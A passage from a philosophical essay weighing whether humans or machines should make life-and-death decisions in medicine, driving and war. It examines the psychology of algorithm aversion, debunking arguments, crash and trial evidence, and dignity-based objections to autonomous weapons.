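One possible reason is that people worry a machine will overlook what is unusual about them. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge propose this explanation, which they call "uniqueness neglect", in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They offered business students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would do it and 26% when a computer would, although the researchers described the two as about equally accurate. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more strongly, and the resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised.

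It also disappeared when the patient was someone else, so uniqueness neglect is a poor explanation for Jason's case, in which the patient is always someone else. People might still worry about how a machine would treat a child, but the experiment suggests they worry mostly about themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues add that people with this worry tend not to ask how well human doctors consider individual circumstances.

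People may also think they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones. In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner asked participants to rate how well they understood the way a human or an algorithm reached a decision, then to try to explain it and rate their understanding again. Ratings fell more for the human, which suggests that participants had been more overconfident about understanding people. The researchers think this happens partly because we assume that others reason as we do. Someone who can imagine deciding whether to operate on a patient may mistake that for knowing how the surgeon would decide.

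Aversion to betrayal may also explain the resistance. In *Betrayal Aversion* (2003), Koehler and Gershoff asked people to choose between two airbags. With one, a driver in a serious crash had a 2% chance of dying. With the other, the chance was 1%, plus an extra 0.01% chance that the force of the airbag would kill the driver. Most people preferred the first airbag, although it carried almost twice the total risk. When the extra 0.01% had nothing to do with the airbag, most chose the safer one. People seem to mind harm more when it comes from something meant to protect them.

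This could help explain why a death caused by a self-driving car seems worse than an ordinary road death. It explains less about the preference for humans, because doctors and soldiers are also supposed to protect people. Koehler and Gershoff found that people wanted harsher punishment for a crime when the criminal had a duty to protect the victim. If betrayal were the main concern, people might well be more afraid of a bad decision by Dr Jones.

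Finally, people may want someone to blame. According to *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026), people who face a high-stakes decision want to be able to question it, get an explanation and hold someone responsible. That is plausible, but much of the experimental evidence concerns blame after an accident. Bonnefon and colleagues report that people blame a self-driving car more than they blame a human driver for a comparable crash. But people usually blame the driver most when a driver and a partly automated car both fail to avoid a pedestrian.

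So people are willing to blame machines, but this only gives them an outlet for anger, because a machine is unaffected by blame and cannot apologise or go to prison. People who want more than that need a human to blame. But the crash experiments do not show that anyone chooses a human decider in order to have someone to blame. Researchers could test this by varying whether a person would answer for the machine's decision and keeping everything else the same.

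People also recognise that human decision-makers have disadvantages. Across five studies, Nyilasy and colleagues found that people rated AI above humans when the job was only to uphold existing moral rules. Participants thought an AI was less likely to have ulterior motives. Bonnefon and colleagues cite growing evidence that groups at risk of biased human decisions may be among the least averse to decisions made by machines.

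### How a cause can discredit a judgement

Suppose that these causes fully explain why many people want a human to decide. Some philosophers would say that we should then give the preference little weight. Their reasoning, known as a debunking argument, goes like this:

1. People judge that a human should make a certain decision.
2. A psychological process explains why they judge this.
3. The process would lead them to the same judgement whether or not it was true.
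4. Their judgement is therefore no evidence that a human should decide, and people who have no other reason to believe it should stop believing it.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives no reason to think the room is at 20 degrees, even if it is.

Peter Singer used an argument of this kind in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). Many people would pull a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would not push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Singer drew on brain-imaging research by Joshua Greene and colleagues to suggest that pushing sets off an emotional reaction to close-up violence, which evolved when people could hit or push each other but had no switches to pull. He argued that it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing was available a million years ago, so the reaction is no reason to treat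 the two cases differently.

In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), Guy Kahane divided debunking arguments into a causal premise about what explains a judgement and an epistemic premise that this process is "off-track", meaning that it does not track the truth. He also pointed out that the argument depends on there being a moral truth to track, which some philosophers deny, and that it is hard to confine to the judgements a debunker dislikes. Evolution probably shaped the belief that pain is bad too, so someone who dismisses the preference for human control because of its emotional origins may have to explain why the concern for saving more lives is any different.

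Psychology can support the second step but often cannot establish the third. To know whether a process would lead people to a moral judgement even if that judgement were false, we need some idea of what would make it true. Singer could not get from brain scans to his conclusion without the moral premise that the age of a method of killing doesn't matter. Hardly anyone would dispute that premise, but the ones needed to debunk the human-control preference are sometimes much more controversial.

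### Which causes look like errors

Debunking works best when the preference depends on a factual claim, because we can check the facts without settling any moral question. For example, in the experiments on seeing a model's errors, people turned away from a model that was better than they were, and most of those who had seen both sets of results had seen it do better. Someone who prefers a human only because they remember one machine error should change their mind when they see the full record. The same applies to a driver who rejects a safer car because he overestimates his own driving, or to a patient who wrongly thinks she understands how her doctor decides.

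The belief that machines ignore individual circumstances is harder to classify, because it is sometimes correct. A program given only a scan cannot account for the patient's dread of surgery or the fact that she has nobody to look after her at home, but one given her full history might account for more than a hurried doctor does. The belief becomes an error when people apply it to every machine without checking.

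We can test whether a preference rests on a factual error by correcting the error and seeing whether the preference remains. When Bigman and Gray's participants were told that HealthComp was right far more often than the doctor, most chose HealthComp, but 28% did not. Some of them may not have believed the figures. The others must have had a reason that did not depend on the success rates, or no reason they could have put into words.

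Wanting to control one's own decisions is a preference, not a belief, so it cannot be false. A person who knowingly gives up a tenth of her expected winnings to bet on herself is not making a mistake, any more than someone who pays extra for a window seat. Her preference is a good reason to let her choose a human surgeon for her own operation, but it gives her no claim to decide who should operate on Jason. It also carries less weight when other people share the risk. A driver may enjoy being in control, but pedestrians get nothing in return for the extra danger.

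Betrayal aversion has elements of both. If I would rather die in an ordinary crash than be killed by my own airbag, I can choose my airbag accordingly, although I might regret the choice once I saw the numbers. A government that chose airbags for everyone on this basis would accept about 99 extra deaths in every 10,000 serious crashes, and it would need a better reason than that some deaths feel like betrayals. An airbag can't make a promise, although its manufacturer may have made one. The reaction makes more sense when the protector is a person who made a promise, because breaking a promise is wrong in itself.

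The wish for someone to blame is much harder to debunk. Suppose people object to CompNet because nobody would answer for the deaths it caused. Whether the process behind this objection is on track depends on whether it matters morally that someone can answer for a killing. Calling the objection a mere psychological need for a scapegoat assumes that it doesn't matter, which is the point in dispute. The same problem arises for dismissing the feeling that a decider should understand what a death means. Experiments can show that people have this feeling and what strengthens it, but not whether a victim is wronged when something that doesn't understand death decides to kill them.

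### Whether people are just used to human decisions

More generally, people may prefer human deciders because humans have nearly always decided. Psychologists call this status quo bias, a preference for an arrangement just because it already exists. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect it in *The Reversal Test* (2006), an article about enhancing human intelligence. If someone thinks that increasing something would have bad consequences overall, we should ask whether reducing it would be bad too. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present level is about as good as any we could move to, which would be quite a coincidence, so they need to explain it. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

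In this case, the quantity is the number of life-and-death decisions that machines make. Many people would object to increasing it. Hardly anyone would want to reduce it either, if that meant that a doctor had to approve every shock from an implanted defibrillator, or that sailors had to aim by hand at incoming missiles. Defenders of the present arrangement can explain why they would not reduce it by saying that humans have no time to make these decisions. But that does not explain why HealthComp should not have more authority, because Dr Jones has time to decide.

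Bostrom and Ord also proposed a "double" version, in which we imagine that the change has already happened and ask whether people would want to undo it. Suppose HealthComp had been making decisions like Jason's for fifty years, with 5 bad outcomes in every 100. A hospital now wants to give these decisions to doctors, who would have 25. Most parents would probably be horrified. Someone who opposes the change in both directions may be attached to whatever is familiar rather than to human judgement.

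There are two good replies. One is that keeping an existing arrangement can have advantages, as Bostrom and Ord accept. Changing it has drawbacks, and a new system may fail in ways nobody has foreseen. Fifty years of use would have revealed many of HealthComp's faults, whereas a new program with the same success rate in a trial might still have faults nobody has found. Someone could therefore oppose both changes without being biased. This reply gets weaker as the machine's record grows, so it supports caution about new machines better than it supports a permanent ban.

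The other reply is that the reversal test is about consequences. Someone who thinks it wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person isn't claiming that the current number of machine decisions is the best one. She might want to abolish landmines and keep defibrillators, so she isn't defending the status quo. Whether she is right depends on whether being killed on a machine's decision is a distinct wrong, and the reversal test wasn't designed to answer that question.

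### What a biased origin leaves open

If a debunking argument succeeds, people's judgement that machines should not decide no longer counts as evidence for that view, but this does not prove that machines should decide. Suppose a poll finds that most people oppose autonomous weapons, and they do so only because they are picturing a machine from a film. Their opposition is then very weak evidence that the weapons are wrong. The weapons could still be wrong, because a belief with a bad origin can be true. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for inferring that a belief is false merely because of where it came from.

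Psychological explanations can also cast doubt on the views of people who favour machines. Hüholt and Szech's participants thought more highly of AI's moral abilities when they could use AI to avoid a difficult choice. A hospital manager or a general may find machines trustworthy for similar reasons, and a company that sells them has a more obvious motive. If we discount the public's discomfort because of its causes, we should examine the causes of an expert's confidence too.

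People can also find good reasons for a belief they first held for bad ones. A campaigner may have turned against autonomous weapons because a film frightened her, and later argued that nobody could be held responsible for the civilians the weapons killed. The film's influence on her doesn't weaken that argument. Her opponents would have to show either that somebody could be held responsible or that it doesn't matter if nobody can.

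## The view that better outcomes should decide

Supporters of the outcome view care less about why people want a human in charge than about who gets hurt as a result. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What matters most about a life-and-death decision is how many people it wrongly kills or injures.
2. For some decisions, a machine would wrongly kill or injure fewer people than the humans who would otherwise decide.
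3. Nothing else at stake in those decisions is important enough to outweigh that difference.
4. The machine should therefore make those decisions, and insisting on a human costs lives.

People who make this argument often leave out the third premise, which the dignity and accountability views reject. The word "wrongly" in the first premise matters most in war, where the law permits soldiers to kill enemy soldiers. A weapon that hit only enemy soldiers could kill more people than a human-controlled one and still do better by this standard. The second premise is a factual claim, and the evidence for it is much better in some fields than in others.

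### The patients a worse decider fails

Suppose 1,000 patients need a decision like Jason's. If doctors succeed 75% of the time and HealthComp succeeds 95% of the time, there would be 250 bad outcomes with the doctors and 50 with HealthComp. A hospital that keeps the doctors in charge therefore accepts 200 extra bad outcomes, some of them deaths and others permanent injuries.

That 200 is a net figure, because HealthComp might fail some patients whom a doctor would have saved. If HealthComp's errors are independent of the doctors', about 238 of the 250 patients whom the doctors fail would have done well with HealthComp, and about 38 of the 50 whom HealthComp fails would have done well with a doctor.

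It is hard to know what the hospital could tell the 238. It could tell a patient who had asked for a doctor that it respected his choice, but Jason never chose. If it said that most people feel more comfortable when a doctor decides, Jason would be facing a higher risk for the sake of other people's comfort. A doctor can answer for the decision, and that may be worth something, but it would have to justify a risk five times as high.

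The 38 deserve an explanation too, and the hospital has a better one for them. Before anyone knew the outcome, each of them faced a 5% risk with HealthComp instead of 25%, so each had good reason to prefer it. This explanation works only if those rates apply to the patient in question. If HealthComp does badly with some rare condition, its average gives people with that condition no reason to prefer it.

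### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made a well-known version of the argument about war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he says he is convinced that robots can obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly.

Arkin's main reason is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who is unsure whether a man is armed may shoot first because waiting could get him killed, but a commander can sacrifice a robot. Designers can also leave out the fear and anger that lead soldiers to commit crimes. Robots could combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and they need not share people's tendency under stress to interpret new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin mentions that this tendency may have contributed to the American warship *Vincennes*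 shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, which might deter them.

Arkin cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and Marines deployed in Iraq as evidence of how humans behave. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants, which meant hitting or kicking someone or damaging property when it was unnecessary. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels.

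These figures make it hard to argue that human control reliably protects civilians. But most of them describe attitudes, and the mistreatment in the survey is much less serious than unlawful killing. They also cannot show that robots would do better. Arkin acknowledged that it was too early to tell whether his project would succeed. The unsolved problems he lists include translating the laws of war into a form a machine can use and building sensors and software that can tell combatants from civilians.

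Some of Arkin's evidence also supports the opposite conclusion. He cites a study of 400 American soldiers in the Second World War, which found that only 15% had fired at the enemy, although 80% had had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned that figure, but if many soldiers are reluctant to kill, their reluctance probably saves some civilians too. A robot that would not take revenge on a village would still obey an order to destroy it, unless someone had designed the robot to refuse. Arkin wants designers to build in such limits, but he also lists how to do so reliably among the unsolved problems.

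*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, goes further than Arkin. It argues that states must deploy autonomous weapons even if they only match the average record of human-in-the-loop systems in following the laws of war, because fewer soldiers would then suffer psychological harm or bear the guilt of killing. But if the records are equal, only the side that owns the weapons benefits, and civilians on the other side are no safer than before.

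### When it is fair to put civilians at risk

Critics often complain that the outcome view treats lives as numbers to add up. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons without doing this. They start from the idea of a tolerance level, which is how reliable a system has to be. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads, temperatures and earthquakes, but not everything, because the money could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller argue that it could likewise be permissible to use a weapon that sometimes attacks a non-combatant by mistake.

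But people who drive over a bridge accept a small risk in return for getting across. Civilians in an enemy country have not agreed to any risk, and the attacking army may be using robots to move risk from its own soldiers onto those civilians. Simpson and Müller explain when this is unfair by adapting an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a small chance of dying.

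| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Protect most people at the expense of the rest | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| Protect everyone, but unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

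The third policy causes fewer deaths than halving everyone's risk, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before, and those people could reasonably object. Nobody could make the same complaint about the last policy, because it makes everybody safer than doing nothing would.

Simpson and Müller think robots could resemble the last policy. The attacker's soldiers would face no risk, and the other side's civilians would face less than they would from a human army. They therefore set two conditions. The weapon must put those civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. Under these conditions, an army may not use a weapon that only matches human performance, nor may it use a riskier weapon just to protect its own soldiers.

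This is a better argument than counting deaths, because it gives each civilian a reason to accept the weapon. Its weak point is the comparison with a human army, which assumes that the attack would have happened anyway. If a government uses robots to attack a town where it would never have sent soldiers, the townspeople face a risk they would otherwise have avoided. Even when the weapon lowers the average risk to civilians, it may raise the risk to some of them, such as a farmer whose tools look like rifles to a sensor.

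### Driving has the best evidence

Most of the evidence on driving comes from Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. A peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It found significantly fewer crashes than human drivers would have had, including fewer that injured someone or set off an airbag. None of the 11 crash types studied was significantly more common.

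Waymo's own researchers have written much of this literature, so an outside check is useful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, published *Rise of the machines* in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that companies must file after a crash and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They compared Waymo's rate of such crashes with the rate in police records for human drivers in the same four cities.

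| Source | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Change from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* | 56.7 million | Intersection crash with an injury | −96% (95% confidence interval 87–99%) |
| Same study | 56.7 million | Intersection crash with an airbag deployed | −91% (95% confidence interval 76–98%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Police-reportable | −68% |
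| Same study | About 50 million | With an injury | −81% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | With an injury | −82% |
| Same data | 271.3 million | With a serious injury or death | −95% |

The 68% reduction is from 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers to 1.28 for Waymo, according to Smart Cities Dive. It is based on 64 Waymo crashes. A simple calculation from that number gives a range of about 60–76% if chance is the only source of error. The comparison may slightly understate Waymo's advantage, because about half of all human crashes never reach police records, while the researchers counted every Waymo crash they thought should have been in those records.

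The results vary by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin. The Austin figure means very little, because Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which a driver with the average human crash rate would have had about two crashes. The San Francisco figure is more puzzling, because Waymo's own data show 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different years and different kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts the human rate to match where its cars drive most in each city. Choices like these can evidently change the measured advantage a great deal.

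The human baseline includes drunk and drowsy drivers. Waymo says it includes them because it wants to measure how its cars change safety on today's roads, and adds that nobody has good mileage data for attentive or professional drivers. That baseline is right for a pedestrian, who cannot choose which drivers she meets. But a sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi would want to know how it compares with drivers like her.

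Waymo also compared its cars with newer human-driven ones, to check that its results weren't only due to modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results, which cover insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Property damage claims were 86% lower than for the newer cars, and injury claims were 90% lower.

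Deaths are harder to assess. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash for every 80 to 90 million miles, so at that rate Waymo's 271 million miles would produce only about three. Waymo therefore groups deaths with serious injuries. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58, which is strong evidence that its cars have fewer severe crashes, but not that they have fewer fatal ones.

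The second premise looks true for the driving that Waymo does now. Human drivers would have had an estimated 841 more injury crashes over the same distance. That figure depends on the baseline, but even a much less favourable baseline would leave a difference of hundreds of crashes.

### The cost of waiting for safer cars

People must also decide how good a machine should be before they allow it on the road. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves modelled hundreds of possible futures for American roads. They compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over several decades, waiting did not save lives in any of the futures, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

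The initial 10% safety advantage accounts for little of that difference. Crashes kill roughly 40,000 Americans a year, so if cars that were 10% safer did a tenth of the driving, they would prevent about 400 deaths a year. Most of the benefit comes from the cars improving and spreading sooner. If companies could improve them just as quickly in private testing, or if early crashes turned the public against them, the case for starting early would be weaker.

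The public seems to want more than a 10% improvement. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu found that people in China would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would meet that standard, since it means five to six times fewer, but the 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes would fall short, at about three times fewer.

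Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of American state road safety officials, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. If better outcomes should decide, he is right unless the stricter standard prevents more harm than it causes by delaying the cars. It might do that by making companies improve their cars faster, or by preventing an early disaster that would set the technology back for years.

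### Medical trials and what they compare

Medical programs often score well on tests, but a better score doesn't necessarily help patients. A program can find more tumours without anyone living longer, if the extra tumours were harmless or doctors would have caught them in time anyway. Trials that follow what happens to patients are therefore more useful than test scores.

Some of the best evidence on deaths comes from one of the simplest machines, the implanted defibrillator. SCD-HeFT, a trial of 2,521 people with heart failure, reported in 2005 that 22% of those given a defibrillator died over nearly four years, compared with 29% of those given a placebo. But a defibrillator acts when no doctor could step in, so the trial did not compare a machine's decision with a human's.

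In other cases a human could decide, but patients never reach one. Wolf and colleagues (2024) studied 164 young people with diabetes, who need regular eye examinations because the disease can damage their sight. Some had an examination in which an AI system made the diagnosis by itself, while the others were referred to an eye specialist as usual. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the others. The trial was too short to show whether this saved anyone's sight. Still, it suggests that if most patients never see a specialist, a somewhat less accurate machine could prevent more harm than specialists do.

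Larger trials have tended to keep doctors in charge. In Sweden's MASAI trial, more than 100,000 women had breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI helped the radiologists and selected which scans needed a second reader. Results published in 2026 showed that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI saved the radiologists a lot of work, apparently without causing them to miss more cancers. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial cannot show what would happen if the AI decided alone.

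None of these trials resembles Jason's case, in which the machine would replace a doctor who is able to decide. Supporters of the outcome view can point to real benefits from medical machines, but a machine that makes such decisions with a 95% success rate, against a doctor's 75%, is still hypothetical.

### The missing evidence on weapons

There seems to be no public figure for autonomous weapons comparable to crashes per million miles for cars. Simpson and Müller call it a "deep and difficult question" whether robots would put civilians at less risk than soldiers do. They note that Arkin predicts robots would, while the roboticist Noel Sharkey predicts they would not.

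One of the few public error rates comes from journalism. In *+972 Magazine* (2024), Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that a check of a sample had found it wrong about 10% of the time. His sources were unnamed intelligence officers, and the military denied using AI to identify militants. Even if the figure is right, it is the error rate of a program that recommended targets to people, and there is no comparable rate for human analysts.

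A single accuracy figure would not be enough in any case, because the number of civilians a weapon endangers depends on who is nearby. Suppose a weapon correctly classifies 95% of combatants and 95% of civilians. Among 500 combatants and 500 civilians, it would mark 475 combatants and 25 civilians as targets. In a town with 50 combatants and 950 civilians, it would mark about 48 of each, so half its targets would be civilians.

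To judge whether a weapon does better than soldiers, outsiders would need to know how often it attacked the wrong people and how often it correctly held fire. They would also need the same figures for human-operated units in similar conditions, including when an enemy was trying to fool those units. Armies have a reason to keep such results secret, since an enemy who knew what a weapon misidentifies could exploit those mistakes. But without the results, outsiders cannot check the second premise.

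Arkin's supporters could fairly reply that there is not much good data on how often soldiers kill the wrong people either. That leaves the comparison unsettled, and Simpson and Müller's first condition permits a weapon only if it reduces the risk. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016), a philosopher who criticises these weapons on other grounds, doubts that anyone will soon be able to use them ethically in cities. But he does not think machines are inherently unable to identify legitimate targets, and he sees a better case for them in some settings. On the outcome view, too, permission should depend on the setting. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles could be permitted, while a robot patrolling a market would not be.

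### What a good record may not cover

Even excellent results apply only to the machine that produced them. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system had about three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of the average human driver. A regulator who approved it on the grounds that self-driving cars are safer would be making a serious mistake. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage because it compares the types of crash that driverless cars and humans have, but this method cannot show who crashes less often.

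Waymo's record also has limits. The human benchmark excludes freeways, the cities it covers get no significant snow, and the comparison does not fully allow for the time of day. Analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Human drivers, too, do worse on unfamiliar roads. The natural reply is to approve a machine only for the conditions in which it has been shown to perform well, and to extend the approval as the evidence grows. This works well for snow or freeways, which a regulator can anticipate, but less well for a rare fault that affects every copy of a machine at once, the main worry behind the precaution view.

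Another objection is that the usual figures leave some harms out. If a patient dies because a robotaxi blocked an ambulance without touching it, crash statistics will not include the death. A government that risks none of its own soldiers may start more wars, and comparisons of how accurately robots and soldiers shoot would not count the extra deaths. Supporters of the outcome view can agree with this, since they want to count every wrongful death. They should also count the harm if patients avoid a hospital because a program makes the decisions there. But some of these effects can be measured only after a machine is in wide use, when it may be difficult to withdraw.

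People also disagree about how safe a machine must be. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than humans is "better than nothing" but not good enough. On the outcome view, a machine should be compared with whatever would otherwise happen. If a human would otherwise be driving, a car that injures fewer people is an improvement, however bad human drivers are. But a city might also be able to run more buses or slow traffic, and comparing robotaxis only with human drivers leaves those options out.

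The outcome view is least useful when people disagree about what a good outcome is, as they do about who should get a kidney first. Its supporters can suggest that people set the priorities and let a machine apply them, but humans would then still be making one of the life-and-death decisions.

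## The view that being killed by a machine is a distinct wrong

Suppose armies published the missing figures, and one autonomous weapon turned out to attack far fewer civilians than soldiers do. On the outcome view, that would be a strong reason to use it. Someone who holds the dignity view could accept the figures and still say the weapon wrongs the people it kills.

The best test of the dignity view is a killing that the law would otherwise allow. If a robot kills a farmer because it mistakes him for a fighter, everyone can agree that something went wrong, whether or not they accept the dignity view. But the laws of war let an armed soldier's enemies kill him in battle, so if a robot wrongs him by killing him there, the wrong must come from the killer being a machine.

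In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Christof Heyns (2013), then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let robots decide whom to kill, even when the targets are enemy fighters. He assumed for the sake of argument that the robots could obey the law and save lives on average. If it is inherently wrong, he wrote, nothing else could justify using them.

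He stopped short of saying that every use of autonomous weapons is wrong. In his report, he asks states that want them to show why particular uses should be permitted, which would be impossible if every use were wrong. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014), his report the following year named dignity, alongside life, as a right that these weapons could affect. In a 2016 essay he went further and argued that a machine's target becomes a mere object, to be destroyed or left alone.

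### A decision by someone who understands it

In his 2013 report, Heyns argued that a human must make the decision to kill and take moral responsibility for each death. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over human life. He compared killing to deciding court cases, which people keep for themselves even though a machine can judge whether a ball was out. He also noted that legal systems avoid trying defendants in their absence.

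Part of this argument concerns the effect of killing on the people responsible for it, rather than on the victim. Heyns thought that people who have to live with killing become more reluctant to do it, and he pointed out that leaders who had made the central military decisions of the world wars went on to found the United Nations. This is a prediction about consequences, and a shaky one, because living through the First World War did not stop people from starting the Second.

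The philosopher Peter Asaro made a legal version of the argument in 2012. According to Heyns, Asaro argued that the law of war implicitly requires a human to decide to use lethal force, so any death resulting from an automated decision is arbitrary. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, 2020) quotes Asaro describing due process as a right to question the rules, and whether they fit the circumstances, by appealing to "informed human rationality and understanding".

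The comparison with a trial doesn't fit war very well, because an enemy soldier gets no hearing before a human shoots him either. It fits policing better, because a suspect facing a police officer can put his hands up and explain himself. Designers could teach a robot to recognise raised hands, but the suspect might need to say something they had not thought of.

Sparrow gives the most developed account of what the victim is owed. He starts from an essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that whatever we do to a person intentionally, even in war, should express an attitude to him as a person that he could recognise. This explains some familiar rules. A soldier who shoots at a machine-gunner is responding to what the gunner is doing, but if he kills the gunner's children to make him surrender, he is using them. Sparrow argues that when a robot selects the target, this relationship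 between two people is missing, and in a sense nobody has decided whether the target should live or die.

### Weapons that already kill strangers

Sparrow himself raises the obvious objection that armies have long killed people without considering them individually. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know who is there, and someone who lays a mine cannot know whom it will kill. If they can still have the right relationship with their victims, it is hard to see why an officer who launches a robot cannot.

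One possible answer is that mines and missiles are wrong too. Many people feel uneasy about them, and Heyns says landmines were banned partly because a machine lacks morality and mortality. But someone who gives this answer also has to object to much of modern warfare, including most artillery and bombing from altitude, so their objection is no longer specifically about machines deciding.

Another answer is that a robot is more than a tool. Sparrow observes that supporters praise robots for making complex decisions without human input, which makes it harder for them to insist that a robot merely carries out the commander's intention. He doesn't think this settles the matter, because supporters may exaggerate what robots can do, and he accepts that some of the weapons in development seem to have no agency at all.

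Sparrow therefore relies instead on what an army expresses by sending a robot. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for him. What counts as contempt depends partly on custom. Sparrow thinks that people already see death by robot as treatment fit for vermin, and that this shared understanding makes it disrespectful. The robot might fire the same missile as a helicopter crew, but he thinks this makes no difference because the commander's weapon is the whole robot, not just the missile.

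This avoids the problem of mines and missiles, because customs can treat similar things differently. But it also makes the wrong depend on what people happen to think. If people got used to robots, as they have to missiles, the disrespect would fade. Sparrow replies that the duty to treat even dead enemies with respect is more basic than the customs that give it content, and that people once accepted chemical weapons too. That's true, but chemical weapons were so objectionable largely because of what they did to people's bodies.

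Even if killing people by machine is disrespectful in a distinct way, that wrong may not be serious enough to outweigh saving lives. Mutilating a corpse is disrespectful too, but hardly anyone would let ten civilians die to prevent soldiers from doing it. In a 2016 response to Sparrow, Jenkins and Purves argue that the line between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. They add that if an army could permissibly send soldiers, and robots would kill fewer civilians, sending the robots is consistent with respect as people ordinarily understand it.

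### What soldiers agree to

Skerker and colleagues try to find a difference between robots and missiles that doesn't depend on custom. They begin by asking why soldiers may kill each other at all.

Their answer starts with the police. People need a police force, so they give up the right not to be arrested, provided the officers follow the rules. Soldiers similarly give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, because otherwise neither side could defend its own country. This agreement is a model of what soldiers accept by taking on the role, not something they sign. It gives up the right only to enemy soldiers, so an ordinary civilian who shot a soldier would generally wrong him.

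A machine, they argue, cannot be a party to this agreement. Only someone who can have duties can receive permission to kill, and having duties requires seeing that a rule against shooting prisoners is different in kind from a rule about matching shirts and ties, not just following both. People can see this because they know they will die and their plans matter to them, and they realise that the same is true of others. Since the enemy soldier never gave a machine permission to target him, an officer who sends one is passing on a permission that wasn't his to pass on, like an accountant who may read a client's financial records but sends them to another firm.

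This explains why a missile is different. An officer chooses its target, and he is one of the people to whom enemy soldiers gave up their right. The view also explains how a robot could wrong a soldier even if it never made a mistake.

Skerker and colleagues concede that an unsophisticated weapon is only a tool, so their objection doesn't apply to it. This has the odd result that a crude robot that fired at anything warm would escape the objection, while one that could recognise surrender and count the civilians nearby might not. They could reply that the crude robot is worse for other reasons, but a soldier facing either robot would not feel more wronged by the cleverer one.

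It is also unclear why soldiers couldn't agree to be targeted by robots. If robots noticed surrender more reliably than frightened young soldiers do, both sides would have a reason to accept them. Skerker and colleagues would answer that a machine cannot receive a permission. But soldiers could instead permit the officer to target them with a robot. Whether that works depends on whether an officer who launches a robot is himself targeting the people it kills, or has handed the targeting to the robot. Skerker and colleagues think he has handed it over, because a sophisticated robot does enough of the choosing that he is no longer the one targeting, even though it cannot take on his duties. This is Sparrow's problem about tools again, and the agreement between soldiers doesn't solve it.

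Many philosophers reject the idea that soldiers on both sides of a war are morally equal, since one side may be the aggressor. Skerker and colleagues say they mainly want to explain why people find autonomous weapons grotesque, and they take no position on whether the objection outweighs any better results the weapons might produce.

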